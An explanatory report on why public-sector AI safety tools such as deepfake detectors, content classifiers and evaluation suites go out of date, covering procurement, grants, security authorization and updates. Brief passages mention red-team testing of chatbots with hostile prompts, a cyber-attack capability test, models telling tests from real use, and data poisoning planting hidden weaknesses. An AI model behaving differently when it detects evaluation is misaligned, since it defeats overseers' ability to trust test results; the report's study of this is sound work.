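# Why public-sector AI safety tools go out of date before they are delivered

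## The tools, the two ways governments pay for them, and what "out of date" means

Governments watch over artificial intelligence with software that detects fake videos, sorts harmful posts from harmless ones, or tests AI models before officials rely on them. A common complaint is that these tools arrive too late, because an agency can need years to buy or fund one, while the AI systems it must deal with change within months. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at all five said the traditional purchasing timetable was a poor match for the speed of AI development.

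To check whether a particular tool was out of date before it was delivered, one has to know what the tool does, how recent the material it is based on is, and how well it worked in the first place.

### Three kinds of tool

A detector is software that estimates whether someone used AI to make or alter an image, video, sound recording or text. South Korea's National Election Commission uses one called Aegis to enforce a ban on realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before an election. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025), human monitors first watch and listen to a video. If they can't decide, they run Aegis and cross-check its result with other models, and AI experts make the final judgement.

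Detectors usually output a number, which people must turn into a decision. The National Forensic Service, which helped to develop Aegis, has an analysis model that gives the probability that a file is synthetic and a manipulation rate over the file's length, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfakes Tracked by AI... Government Develops Analysis Model*. The election commission usually then requests deletion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reported that the commission had made 8,832 deletion requests by 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections, and that authorities had also issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and made one request for investigation.

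A content classifier sorts material into categories such as extremist, abusive or permitted, whether a person or a machine made it. All 14 of Germany's media authorities use one called KIVI. The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, which commissioned KIVI, explains in *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech* that the tool scans more than 10,000 public profiles and websites a day and labels each hit with a likely violation, such as hate speech or pornography. Staff review every hit. They send confirmed cases to the legal team and return the rest to the tool as corrections.

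An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other US agencies, runs such tests on commercial chatbots. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described them in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. Testers try a model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives it), then with an ordinary one, then with a hostile one. They look at resistance to attack and at hate speech, among other things, and take the results to a safety board. (The GSA also calls its whole USAi platform, where federal staff try out different models, an "evaluation suite", which is a looser use of the phrase.)

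The government may still let agencies buy a model that gets a bad result. In The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that safety concerns were largely why the GSA had kept Grok off USAi. But the GSA had made a deal that let agencies buy Grok, FedScoop reported.

### Buying a tool and funding one

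KIVI and Aegis reached their users in different ways. The North Rhine-Westphalia authority wanted a tool for its own work, commissioned a feasibility study in 2019, and had the Berlin company Condat AG start building KIVI in 2020. This is procurement, in which an agency buys a product or a service. In January 2026, the authority's media commission chose procurement again for KIVI's further development (Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, *Beschluss der 42. Sitzung der Medienkommission*, 2026).

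Aegis came out of a research program that a state funding institute paid for and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute organized. The participants included two universities, a company that generates AI faces and voices, and a film production company. The forensic service began its research in April 2024, and the election commission was using Aegis a year later.

US law separates the two ways of paying by purpose. Under the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It must use a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose by giving a recipient money or something else of value, and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be substantially involved,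 it uses a cooperative agreement.

Contracts and grants set different obligations, which affects how easily a tool can be kept current. Under a contract, according to OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a guide from the US Energy Department, the government describes the work, the contractor must deliver it, and any modification must meet strict standards. A grant applicant defines the work, only has to make its best effort, can revise the plan easily and owns the resulting intellectual property. So a university team on a grant can turn to this year's video generators fairly freely, while a contractor might need a formal change to the contract. But the university team hasn't promised the agency a working program. A grant can end in a good paper and a prototype that no official can use, and the agency may then have to start a purchase anyway.

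Some arrangements fall between the two. Certain US agencies can sign "other transaction agreements", which cover research, prototypes and follow-on production and are generally exempt from federal acquisition regulations. According to GAO, the Defense Department used these agreements in July 2025 to award up to $200 million each to four AI companies. Within ordinary procurement, agencies can also choose between a product, such as a copy of some software, and a service, in which the vendor continuously supplies AI capabilities and outputs. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services, and GAO concluded that a service is often the better choice because AI needs continued assessment after delivery.

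### Recall, false alarms and AUC

To tell whether a detector has got worse, we need a measure of how good it was. As an invented example, suppose a detector gives every video a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for videos it judges more likely to be fake, and a tester runs it on 100 fake and 100 real videos.

| Score | Fake videos | Real videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 to 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 60 to 79 | 30 | 8 |
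| 40 to 59 | 12 | 20 |
| 20 to 39 | 6 | 30 |
| 0 to 19 | 2 | 40 |

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the software flags a video. With a threshold of 60, it flags 80 of the 100 fakes, so its recall (the share of fakes it catches) is 80%. It also flags 10 of the 100 real videos, a false alarm rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 80 cuts the false alarm rate to 2% but also cuts recall to 50%. Lowering it to 40 raises recall to 92% but also raises the false alarm rate to 30%.

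AUC, also written AUROC, sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The 100 fakes and 100 real videos in the table form 10,000 pairs. The fake is in a higher band in 8,680 of them and in the same band in 840, so the AUC is (8,680 + 420) / 10,000, or 91%.

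A tool with a decent AUC can still be useless, though. Suppose all 100 fakes from a new generator score between 40 and 59. The AUC against the same real videos is still 80%, but an office that has left its threshold at 60 catches none of the fakes.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) quotes South Korea's interior ministry as giving an accuracy of about 92% for a detector it planned to use in the June 2026 local elections. On 100 real and 100 fake videos, a detector that catches every fake but wrongly flags 16 real videos scores 92%. A detector that misses 16 fakes but flags no real videos also scores 92%, though an election official would treat the two very differently.

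The detector's flags are also less reliable when fakes are rare. If an office screens 10,000 videos and 100 are fake, the detector in the table, set at 60, flags 80 fakes and 990 real videos. Only about one flag in thirteen is right, which is a good reason to have people check the output before anyone demands a deletion.

### Freeze date, delivery lag, useful life and refresh interval

A hypothetical police laboratory is buying a detector for face-swapped videos. The laboratory wants recall of at least 75% and a false-alarm rate of no more than 10%.

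The vendor stops collecting videos for training and testing on 1 April 2024. This is the freeze date, the date of the newest data or AI systems that the makers used to build or test the tool. The laboratory first uses the detector on 1 October 2025. The delivery lag, L, is the time from the freeze date to first use, in this case 18 months.

The laboratory then tests the delivered version on fakes from successive months. Recall stays above 75% for fakes in circulation up to 1 April 2025 and falls below 75% after that. The useful life, H, is the time after the freeze date during which the tool stays above the stated minimum. Here, H is 12 months. On its first day of use, the detector has H − L, or minus six months, of useful life left, meaning that it went out of date six months before it was delivered. With an H of 30 months, the same slow delivery would have left a year of useful life.

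If the vendor installs a new version on 1 April 2026 and another on 1 October 2026, the refresh interval, R, which is the time between one update and the next, is six months. Each version has its own freeze date. If the vendor needs three months to get from fresh data to an installed update, the data are three months old when a version goes live and nine months old when the next one replaces it, which is within the 12-month useful life. With yearly updates, the data would reach 15 months, and the detector would be below standard for the last three months of every cycle. A tool therefore stays current only if the lag of each update plus R is no longer than H.

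L is measured from the freeze date, regardless of the date on the contract. Senior leaders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract can take two years to award. Even after such a delay, a vendor who retrains the model in the final month can deliver one that is up to date. Conversely, an agency can take only a week to buy an off-the-shelf program whose newest training data are three years old.

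H is hard to pin down for a different reason. It depends on the minimum performance the buyer sets and on which generators people actually use. A laboratory that accepts 60% recall gets a longer useful life from the same software than one that requires more. Evaluation suites need a different measure. One way they go out of date is saturation, when the best models pass almost every test and their scores are too close to tell them apart.

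### Out of date, or broken in some other way

A tool is out of date, or stale, if it worked on the AI systems it was built for but no longer works well enough on those now in use. Showing this requires evidence of both the earlier success and the current failure, and people who complain about a bad tool often have evidence only of the failure. GAO uses the term "model drift" for a closely related problem, in which an AI system becomes less reliable over time.

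Some tools never worked outside the laboratory. A detector can do well on clean, high-resolution test files but fail on footage that social media sites have compressed several times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting guidelines for forensic examiners that deal with this problem. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* calls for tests on "dirty" evidence, such as low-bitrate surveillance video.

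Evaluation suites can also mislead for reasons unrelated to their age. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which NIST has since renamed) tested whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model could attack a well-defended company, and that was already true when the network was built. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which can make even a new suite misleading.

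Other tools work but do too little good because staff don't run them or can't access the material. A Korean election official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission struggles to identify content in closed spaces such as KakaoTalk group chats. Retraining Aegis would not give the commission access to those chats.

Some tools also don't meet the buyer's need. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Effective media supervision on the net* describes KIVI as trained only for German-language text, so it would have been the wrong tool for an office that mainly had to police posts in another language. Purchases that start with the vendor clearly carry this risk. GAO found that the GSA had acquired maintenance-tracking software with a chatbot that the vendor had added without any defined requirement for one.

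A tester can tell these failures apart by running one version of the tool, at one threshold, on both old and new material. NIST's program takes a similar approach, training detectors on older fakes and testing them on older and newer ones. The old material should include both clean copies and copies in the condition in which an office would receive them.

| What went wrong | Old fakes, clean | Old fakes, as received | New fakes, as received | Further evidence |
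| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out of date | Good | Good | Poor | None needed |
| Never worked outside the laboratory | Good | Poor | Poor | None needed |
| Works, but staff do not use it | Good | Good | Good | Few runs in the usage log |
| Built for the wrong need | Good | Good | Good | Staff mostly face cases of another kind |

Testers are most tempted to skip the middle column of results. Without it, they can't tell whether a detector that does well on clean fakes from 2023 and badly on compressed fakes from 2026 is out of date or never could handle compression. Differences in language, length and the kind of people on screen can mislead in the same way, so the tester should match those too. The test should also include new real videos, because a detector can get worse by flagging more real videos as fake.

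The number of fakes a tool has found does not show whether it still works. Ahn reports ministry figures showing that South Korean authorities detected 388 illegal AI-made election items around the 2024 general election and 10,510 around the 2025 presidential election. More fakes, more people looking or better software would each raise that number. To find out whether the 2025 detector still worked in 2026, someone would have to run the 2025 version on fakes from both years.

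## Where the time goes before a tool is delivered

Suppose a US agency with no money set aside for a deepfake detector decides in April 2026 that it needs one. If each stage of the purchase takes a typical length of time, staff will start using the detector around the end of August 2028, 29 months later. The delivery lag would be only about half as long. It starts in the summer of 2027, because a vendor that answers a solicitation (a formal request for offers) that October can offer a detector trained on videos from that summer.

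### Budget, requirements and approvals

Agencies first have to wait for money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025), planning for a federal budget starts about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers. Planning for fiscal 2028, which starts on 1 October 2027, therefore began in spring 2026. Agencies usually send their requests to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, in September, 13 months before the fiscal year begins. The president must send Congress a budget by the first Monday in February, and agencies can't spend the money until Congress has appropriated it.

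These dates slip. President Trump had still not sent Congress the full fiscal 2026 request by 22 May 2025, more than three months after the deadline. When Congress is late, it can pass a stopgap law that keeps existing programs going, but that is little help to an office that wants to start a new one. An agency with room in its current budget can skip this wait, and a license for a commercial detector may well be cheap enough to fit.

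Officials also have to define what they need, find out what the market offers and get the purchase approved. Recent figures for this stage are scarce. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) lists four milestones that the Defense Department used to record before the solicitation for purchases above $250 million: an approved acquisition strategy, an approved justification, a funded purchase request and a complete package of requirements. The military services and the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for them, found the tool for tracking these milestones burdensome, and its data had gaps. According to GAO, the department stopped requiring them to use it in October 2024 and left them to monitor award times on their own systems.

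GAO's *Information Technology* (1995) has the best breakdown of this stage, based on questionnaires that contracting officers answered about 2,720 federal IT contracts. The longest single step was from the notice that a solicitation was coming to the solicitation itself, which took an average of 57 days for contracts worth $25,000 to $250,000 and 98 days for those worth $2.5 million to $25 million. More recent evidence comes mainly from officials' accounts. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO for its April 2026 review that contract approval alone can take up to a year, and they also blamed market research requirements for delays.

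Delay at this point can make the requirement out of date even if the product is new. An agency that asks for a face-swap detector in 2026 might get an excellent one in 2028, when most of the fakes it receives are videos generated from scratch. Officials can amend a solicitation to update the requirement, but that may add to the delay. In the 1995 survey, contracts with amended solicitations took 45 days longer on average in the smallest size group and 406 days longer in the largest. Complicated purchases probably attract more amendments, so the amendments can't explain the whole gap.

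### From solicitation to award

After the agency issues the solicitation, vendors submit offers, officials assess the technology and the price and may negotiate with vendors, and the agency signs a contract. The government calls the time from solicitation to signature the procurement administrative lead time. GAO calculated this lead time for defense awards above $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. Placing an order under a contract that already sets the general terms is much quicker than signing a new stand-alone contract.

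| Total value | New stand-alone contract, median days | Order on an existing contract, median days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250,000 to under $10 million | 90 | 18 |
| $10 million to under $50 million | 132 | 76 |
| $50 million to under $250 million | 213 | 134 |
| $250 million or more | 322 | 129 |

A detector that costs less than $10 million would therefore typically take three months with a new contract and less than three weeks with an order. It would typically take longer if it still had to be developed, since the median was 25 days for information technology but 137 days for research and development, and 247 days for the Army's research and development.

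Agencies have been moving toward the quicker method of ordering through established contracts. They spent more this way in fiscal 2025 and slowed new awards, according to Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026), which puts the average new order on governmentwide contracts at $429,000. Even the official targets for bigger purchases are long. The Army allows 80 days for some orders worth $100 million to $250 million and 270 days for new contracts of that size, Federal News Network reports.

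Individual purchases can take much more or less time than the median. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2018) looked at 129 contracts related to weapon systems and found that the time from solicitation to award ranged from less than a month to over four years. GAO saw no pattern by contract value in that sample, though the much larger data set behind the table shows a clear one.

For an existing product, the freeze date usually falls shortly before the vendor makes its offer, because officials need something to evaluate and OMB encourages agencies to test AI products before they award a contract. If the vendor delivers the version it offered, the delivery lag includes the evaluation, the negotiation and everything afterwards. With a custom-built detector, the vendor may collect most of its data after the award, so the tool can be more up to date when it arrives, even though the agency waits longer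 for it.

The terms of a solicitation can make the freeze date even earlier. For example, when the Air Force was buying satellite terminals, it told bidders that their terminals must already be certified when they submitted their proposals. One bidder, ATP Gov, offered a certified terminal for about $300 million, but the Air Force chose a cheaper one that still needed recertification after a modification. ATP Gov protested that it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait, and GAO (2025), which rules on such protests, upheld the complaint. An agency that requires detectors to be certified already could similarly steer vendors toward older versions.

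A protest can hold up a purchase after the award. GAO has 100 days to decide one, and it met that limit in every case in fiscal 2025. It upheld 14% of the protests it decided on the merits, but protesters got some relief in 52% of cases, largely because agencies agreed to corrective action before GAO ruled. Corrective action can include evaluating the offers again, which takes more time.

By GAO's count, though, vendors protest only about 1.5% of defense procurements, so a 100-day delay for each protest would average a day and a half across all procurements. The risk used to be much greater for large IT contracts. In the 1995 survey, vendors protested 44% of those worth $25 million or more, and the protested ones took 222 days longer on average.

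### A 32-day median and a two-year wait

GAO's April 2026 review is much less encouraging than its lead-time data. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, covering 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department found the traditional timetable a poor match for AI. Staff on the Army's Project Linchpin, which is setting up AI infrastructure for the department, said that the usual pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't fit AI. VA leaders said that awards can take two years and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation.

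GAO picked the 13 acquisitions for variety, so the results can't be generalized to all federal AI purchases. None of the 13 is a deepfake detector. The two-year figure is an official's estimate of how long an award can take, so although it is good evidence that long waits happen, it is weak evidence of how common they are.

The median defense lead time fell from 41 days in fiscal 2019 to 32 days in fiscal 2022, but for awards of $50 million or more it rose from 185 days to 255. Those large awards made up less than 5% of the total, so they had little effect on the overall median.

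The median can be short even when waits are long, mainly because the lead-time measure covers only the time from solicitation to signature. For example, a purchase that needed a year of planning and approvals, 32 days from solicitation to award, and seven more months for security approval would take about 20 months, but the official statistic would include only the 32 days. If officials did more of the work before issuing the solicitation, the statistic would improve without anyone getting the tool sooner.

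The median time in GAO's data is also a poor guide to how long it takes to choose between competing AI products, because it includes many same-day orders. Orders on existing contracts made up 78% of the 235,158 awards. More than 57,000 of these orders came from the Defense Logistics Agency, which often uses automation to order routine supplies. Almost 90% of the agency's orders had the same date for solicitation and signature, so they counted as taking less than a day. These made up about a fifth of all the awards.

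Complaints about slow procurement also long predate the current AI boom. In the 1995 survey, IT contracts worth less than $250,000 took an average of 158 days, and those worth $25 million or more took 669 days. Software contracts worth $2.5 million to $25 million took 579 days, or about 19 months, compared with 357 days for hardware. GAO's figures include time before the solicitation and are averages, which a few very slow purchases can pull up, so the drop from 158 days to 32 can't be read as progress.

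When GSA still had to approve many large IT purchases, it and GAO disagreed about when to start counting the wait. GSA's records showed that approval took 13 days on average, counted from the day it accepted a request as ready for review. GAO found that agencies waited 60 to 90 days for approval of contracts worth $2.5 million or more, counted from the day the agency's contracting office approved the request and sent it on.

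### Security approval and first use

After signing a contract, an agency still has to get the software's security approved. OMB tells agencies to get this approval from an official, called an authorization to operate, before they deploy AI. It takes an average of 210 days across the federal government, according to Tony Brannum, a senior technology official at the Department of Agriculture quoted by MeriTalk. Brannum said the department had cut this to as little as two months in some cases. The average is only a rough guide, because it comes from a conference remark and isn't broken down by type of system.

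The Pentagon can be slower. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* that authorization can take as long as two years, so software and AI models would be outdated before they reached users. Still, Stanley was describing the slow end of the range, and he was promoting a plan to have AI agents do the compliance paperwork.

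Officials disagree about what causes the delay. Nick Polk, OMB's director of cybersecurity, described a process in which "nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes'", and wants earlier decisions. Victoria Yan Pillitteri of NIST blames agencies that work through every security control on a list instead of choosing those that fit the risk. If Pillitteri is right, much of the delay is avoidable under the existing rules. But authorization remains a major barrier to getting secure systems to the military despite decades of reform attempts, according to *Outpaced* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

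Software that runs in the cloud generally also needs a security review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, whose results many agencies can reuse. GSA (2025), which runs the program, announced in August of that year that authorization times had fallen from over a year on average to about five weeks. This figure, too, depends on when the count starts. Less than two weeks earlier, FedRAMP (2025) had given "under five weeks" as the typical review time for services in its queue, which leaves out the vendor's preparation. FedRAMP (2025) reported that the final review took less than 30 days by the end of September.

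The program has also been building a more automated process called 20x. In November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full version of 20x at a level close to the old "moderate" one. An agency still has to authorize its own use of a cloud service, but Brannum said the faster FedRAMP reviews had helped shorten that step.

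Authorization matters so much for the delivery lag because it comes after the freeze date on nearly every route, so the finished detector's training data get older while reviewers examine its security. Some tools never reach the next stage. For example, VA paid for a program that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, then retired it in January 2023 before it had entered production. Officials had decided that it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost, so faster authorization would not have changed the outcome.

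### Grants

A grant goes through a call for proposals, a review, a signature, a project period and, if all goes well, a handover to an agency that can use the result. Under the 2021 regulation for Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, applicants should hear the outcome within five months of the proposal deadline, and successful ones should have a signed agreement within eight months of it. Exceptions are allowed, for instance for very complex projects. The US National Science Foundation has long aimed to tell applicants within six months whether it will recommend their project for funding, and its grants office then normally needs about a month more to make the award.

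These timings also start too late to include the months that officials spend writing the call and researchers spend answering it. A call written before a new kind of video generator appears can fund a project that starts a year or more afterwards.

The project usually takes much longer than the selection. Research grants commonly run for three years, and larger European projects often run for four. The freeze date can fall almost anywhere in that period. A team that builds its collection of fakes in the first year and spends the next two improving its algorithm will finish with a detector based on two-year-old material. Another team with the same grant could keep adding new fakes until the last few months. Grant holders can usually revise their plans easily, so the choice is largely theirs. They may have good scientific reasons to stop collecting early, since researchers can only compare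 versions of an algorithm fairly if they test them on the same data.

Handover has no comparable deadline. The university typically owns the software, and the agency may need a license, a company to turn the prototype into a supported product, and an authorization to operate. In effect, the agency starts a purchase when the grant ends. The VA leaders told GAO that many agencies struggle to move quickly from pilot to production, and a university prototype needs more work than most pilots to reach production.

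Publicly funded research can be much faster when the user takes part from the start. South Korea's election commission was using Aegis about a year after the forensic service began its research. The election calendar gave everyone a fixed deadline, which an ordinary research grant doesn't have.

### Delivery lag on three routes

The table below adds up the stages for an order on an existing contract, a new contract that needs new money, and a US research grant followed by a new contract. It uses rounded medians for defense purchases under $10 million, the 210-day average for authorization, and the National Science Foundation's usual times. The remaining values are assumptions: a vendor needs three months to turn its newest data into the version it offers, a research team stops collecting data a year before its three-year project ends, and installation and training take a month. On all three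 routes, the agency receives the version it was offered and no one files a protest.

| Months | Order on an existing contract | New contract, new money | Grant, then new contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget cycle, or grant review and signature | None | 18 | 7 |
| Research project | None | None | 36 |
| Freeze date to solicitation | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Solicitation to award | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Authorization to operate | 7 | 7 | 7 |
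| Installation and training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delivery lag (L)** | **12** | **14** | **23** |
| **Total wait** | **9** | **29** | **54** |

The delivery lag is the sum of the four rows above it. The total wait starts at the solicitation for the order, at budget planning for the new contract, and at the application deadline for the grant. It excludes the months between the freeze date and the solicitation, which overlap with earlier stages or come before the wait begins. For the order, it also excludes planning and approvals, which could add between a few weeks and the year that VA leaders described. For the contract and the grant, officials are assumed to finish that work while they wait for the money or the research.

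The agency waits more than three times as long for a new contract as for an order, but the detector it receives is only two months more out of date. Authorization time affects the lag most on both routes. The three lags fall to 7, 9 and 18 months if authorization takes two months, as in the Agriculture Department's best cases, and rise to 29, 31 and 40 months if it takes two years. Halving the time from solicitation to award would save about six weeks on a new contract and about two weeks on an order.

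## Why a delivered tool is seldom updated

Suppose a US agency has used a deepfake detector for a year, and many of the fakes it now receives come from generators the vendor never trained the detector on. Before staff can use a better version, someone has to notice that the detector is missing more fakes. The contract has to cover retraining, or the agency has to amend it. The agency also needs funds it is allowed to spend on the update, and someone needs access to both the model and suitable new data. A security official may then have to approve the result. The update can stall at any of these steps.

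Some tools avoid most of these problems. A vendor that sells the same program to many customers may improve it for all of them. GAO observed in its April 2026 review that agencies can get upgrades faster when they buy what vendors offer than when they plan a purchase around their own requirements.

### Noticing the decline

A detector that misses a fake gives no error message. Staff see a low score and treat the video as real. To find out whether recall has fallen, the agency needs recent videos that it knows to be fake or real, and someone who can run the test and interpret the result. OMB says agencies should be able to monitor an AI system regularly, and that independent evaluations should use data that the vendor can't access and that closely resemble what the system handles in use. But NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet, so an agency may have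 to design much of the testing itself.

Officials at all five agencies in the review said they had too little access to technical experts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for instance, uses machine learning to spot unusual network activity and relies on specialists to oversee the vendor after the contract is awarded. Its officials said trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their acquisition work.

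The Pentagon has an office for this kind of work, the Responsible AI Division. Its task includes building trust in AI through testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its current restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

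The central office mostly provides guidance and leaves the military services and defense agencies to carry it out, so the vacancies don't show that any particular tool went unmonitored. GAO's survey of ten of these services and agencies is more direct evidence. Each answered questions about one AI system in summer 2025. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Ten hand-picked systems can't represent the 378 the department had reported by February 2026, but it is worrying that three respondents couldn't answer such a basic question.

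The Pentagon has also lost people who test weapons independently. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational test office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had risen to 45 by September, but the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the dropped programs had finished testing or ended, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reported that 78,000 civilian employees left the department in 2025. It is hard to tell how many of them could have evaluated an AI model, because the department has not yet acted on GAO's recommendation to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce.

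Even when staff notice a problem, the knowledge can be lost. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for a model that assessed disaster damage to buildings from aerial images. Staff found that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwellings, and they expected errors in regions that didn't resemble the training images. They told the vendor about the accuracy problems but, according to GAO, kept no record of what they had said. FEMA then chose to keep the vendor for another 12 months, although officials reported in February 2026 that they had retired the tool.

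### Requirements fixed at signature

Suppose a contract requires a detector to catch 75% of the fakes in a set of face-swap videos that the agency assembled in 2027. The detector passes the test and the vendor gets paid. By 2029, the detector catches only 50% of the fakes the agency receives. The vendor hasn't broken the contract, since the detector still meets the requirement on the 2027 set. Unless the contract also requires later tests and retraining, the agency has to pay for them separately.

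FEMA ran into this problem with a different tool, which used generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster risks. Officials couldn't meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they ordered through an existing one. Ordering this way saves months before delivery, but in this case it limited the AI terms officials could add, and they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after award to improve its planning features. Other existing contracts may have better terms.

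A new contract doesn't guarantee good terms either. The Pentagon funded Maven, which uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as soon as possible. Officials later told GAO that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliverables their software development approach depended on. They have since been adding metrics and minimum model performance to follow-on contracts. This suggests that written requirements matter, and shows that a program can repair its terms if it keeps signing new contracts.

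To amend a contract, the agency has to describe the new work, agree on a price with the vendor and find the money. The vendor has a strong position in this negotiation if no one else can retrain its model. Federal law also limits what the agency can add, because it generally requires competition for new purchases. Retraining the face-swap detector on newer face swaps would probably fall within the original contract's scope. Adding a detector for cloned voices might not, in which case the agency would have to hold a new competition or justify skipping it.

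Amendments can also take effort away from improving the tool. According to CSET, contractors often learn what a security official expects only after signing the contract. The program then has to modify the contract, change its schedule and divert resources from planned features to compliance.

### Development money and maintenance money

Traditional budgets treat software somewhat like a vehicle, which a program develops, delivers and then keeps in repair. Army officials on Project Linchpin thought this five-year pattern unsuited to AI. Maintaining ordinary software mostly means fixing faults and closing security holes, but maintaining a detector means collecting and labeling new fakes, then retraining and retesting the model, which is much the same work as developing it.

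Federal law restricts each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress provided it. Defense money for research and development is normally available for two years, and money for operation and maintenance for one. An office can argue that retraining a detector to restore its old accuracy is maintenance. That argument is weaker if the office wants the detector to handle a new kind of fake, even though both jobs may be necessary to keep the tool useful.

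Agencies may also ask for too little money. Linchpin officials told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure it needs for years afterwards, so a tool can prove too expensive to sustain. License fees can also be unexpectedly high. The Army received proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI targeting software on a new combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It rejected them and is looking for cheaper terms.

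### Access to the model and the data

To retrain a detector, a team needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training code, the old labeled data, and new examples. The vendor usually has the first three, but the agency may have the best new examples because people keep sending it suspicious files, so neither can retrain the detector well alone. If the contract gives the agency only a license to run the program, the agency can't hand the model to a competitor when the vendor loses interest, raises its price, or goes out of business.

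Officials at all five agencies told GAO that establishing data ownership and intellectual property rights was a challenge. FEMA's damage-assessment team didn't obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it couldn't share the model's outputs with federal and state partners. Maven officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to work out what rights they needed, and still wanted more training on the contract clauses afterwards. Some officials with more established programs said the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. That seems right for detectors, because a team with good labeled data can train a new model, and an old model is of limited use without data to retrain it.

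Even an agency with full rights may not know how the model was built. An Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A tester who doesn't know which generators' output a detector was trained on can still measure its recall on new fakes, but will find it harder to work out which examples to add to the training data.

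### Another security review

An authorization to operate covers a system as it was when an official approved it. Under current requirements, a program has to document significant changes and may have to submit them for another review, but according to CSET, no one has defined "significant" precisely. In a hypothetical case that CSET based on practitioners' accounts, a program manager can either install an update and risk a later objection or wait months while users go without the fixes.

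It is hard to decide how much security review a retrained detector needs. Retraining may change only the weights and leave the code, users and network connections the same, which favors a light review. But someone who tampers with the training data can plant a hidden weakness in the weights, so a reviewer can't approve the new version without checking it. Establishing whether the detector has become more accurate requires a separate test.

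Long reviews can make frequent updates almost impossible. Suppose each retrained version needs three months of preparation and then seven months of security review, so its data are ten months old on arrival. If a version is useful only until its data are 12 months old, the agency has to install a new one every two months to stay current, with three or four under review at once. CSET found no consistent government-wide measure of how long authorization takes, and reviews of updates may well be much shorter. It notes that programs with an initial approval and automated checks can get later approvals far more quickly, and that most claims of very fast authorization come from such programs.

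CSET also found that officials tend to grant approvals for one to three years and review the system again only when the approval expires. If an agency holds back retraining until then, a three-year approval means the tool is updated only every three years. Even with an instant review and data only three months old, a detector with a 12-month useful life would be up to standard for nine months and out of date for the other 27. A shorter approval means an earlier review, but officials may choose it for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a program having guaranteed funding for only one year.

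### When a research grant ends

After a procurement contract ends, the agency can still pay the vendor for more work. But a research grant generally pays for work within a set period, after which the university may own a promising detector that no one is obliged to maintain. The doctoral student who trained it may have graduated, and the next student needs a thesis on something new. Collecting new fakes and retraining the detector on them is useful but hard to present as original research in another grant application.

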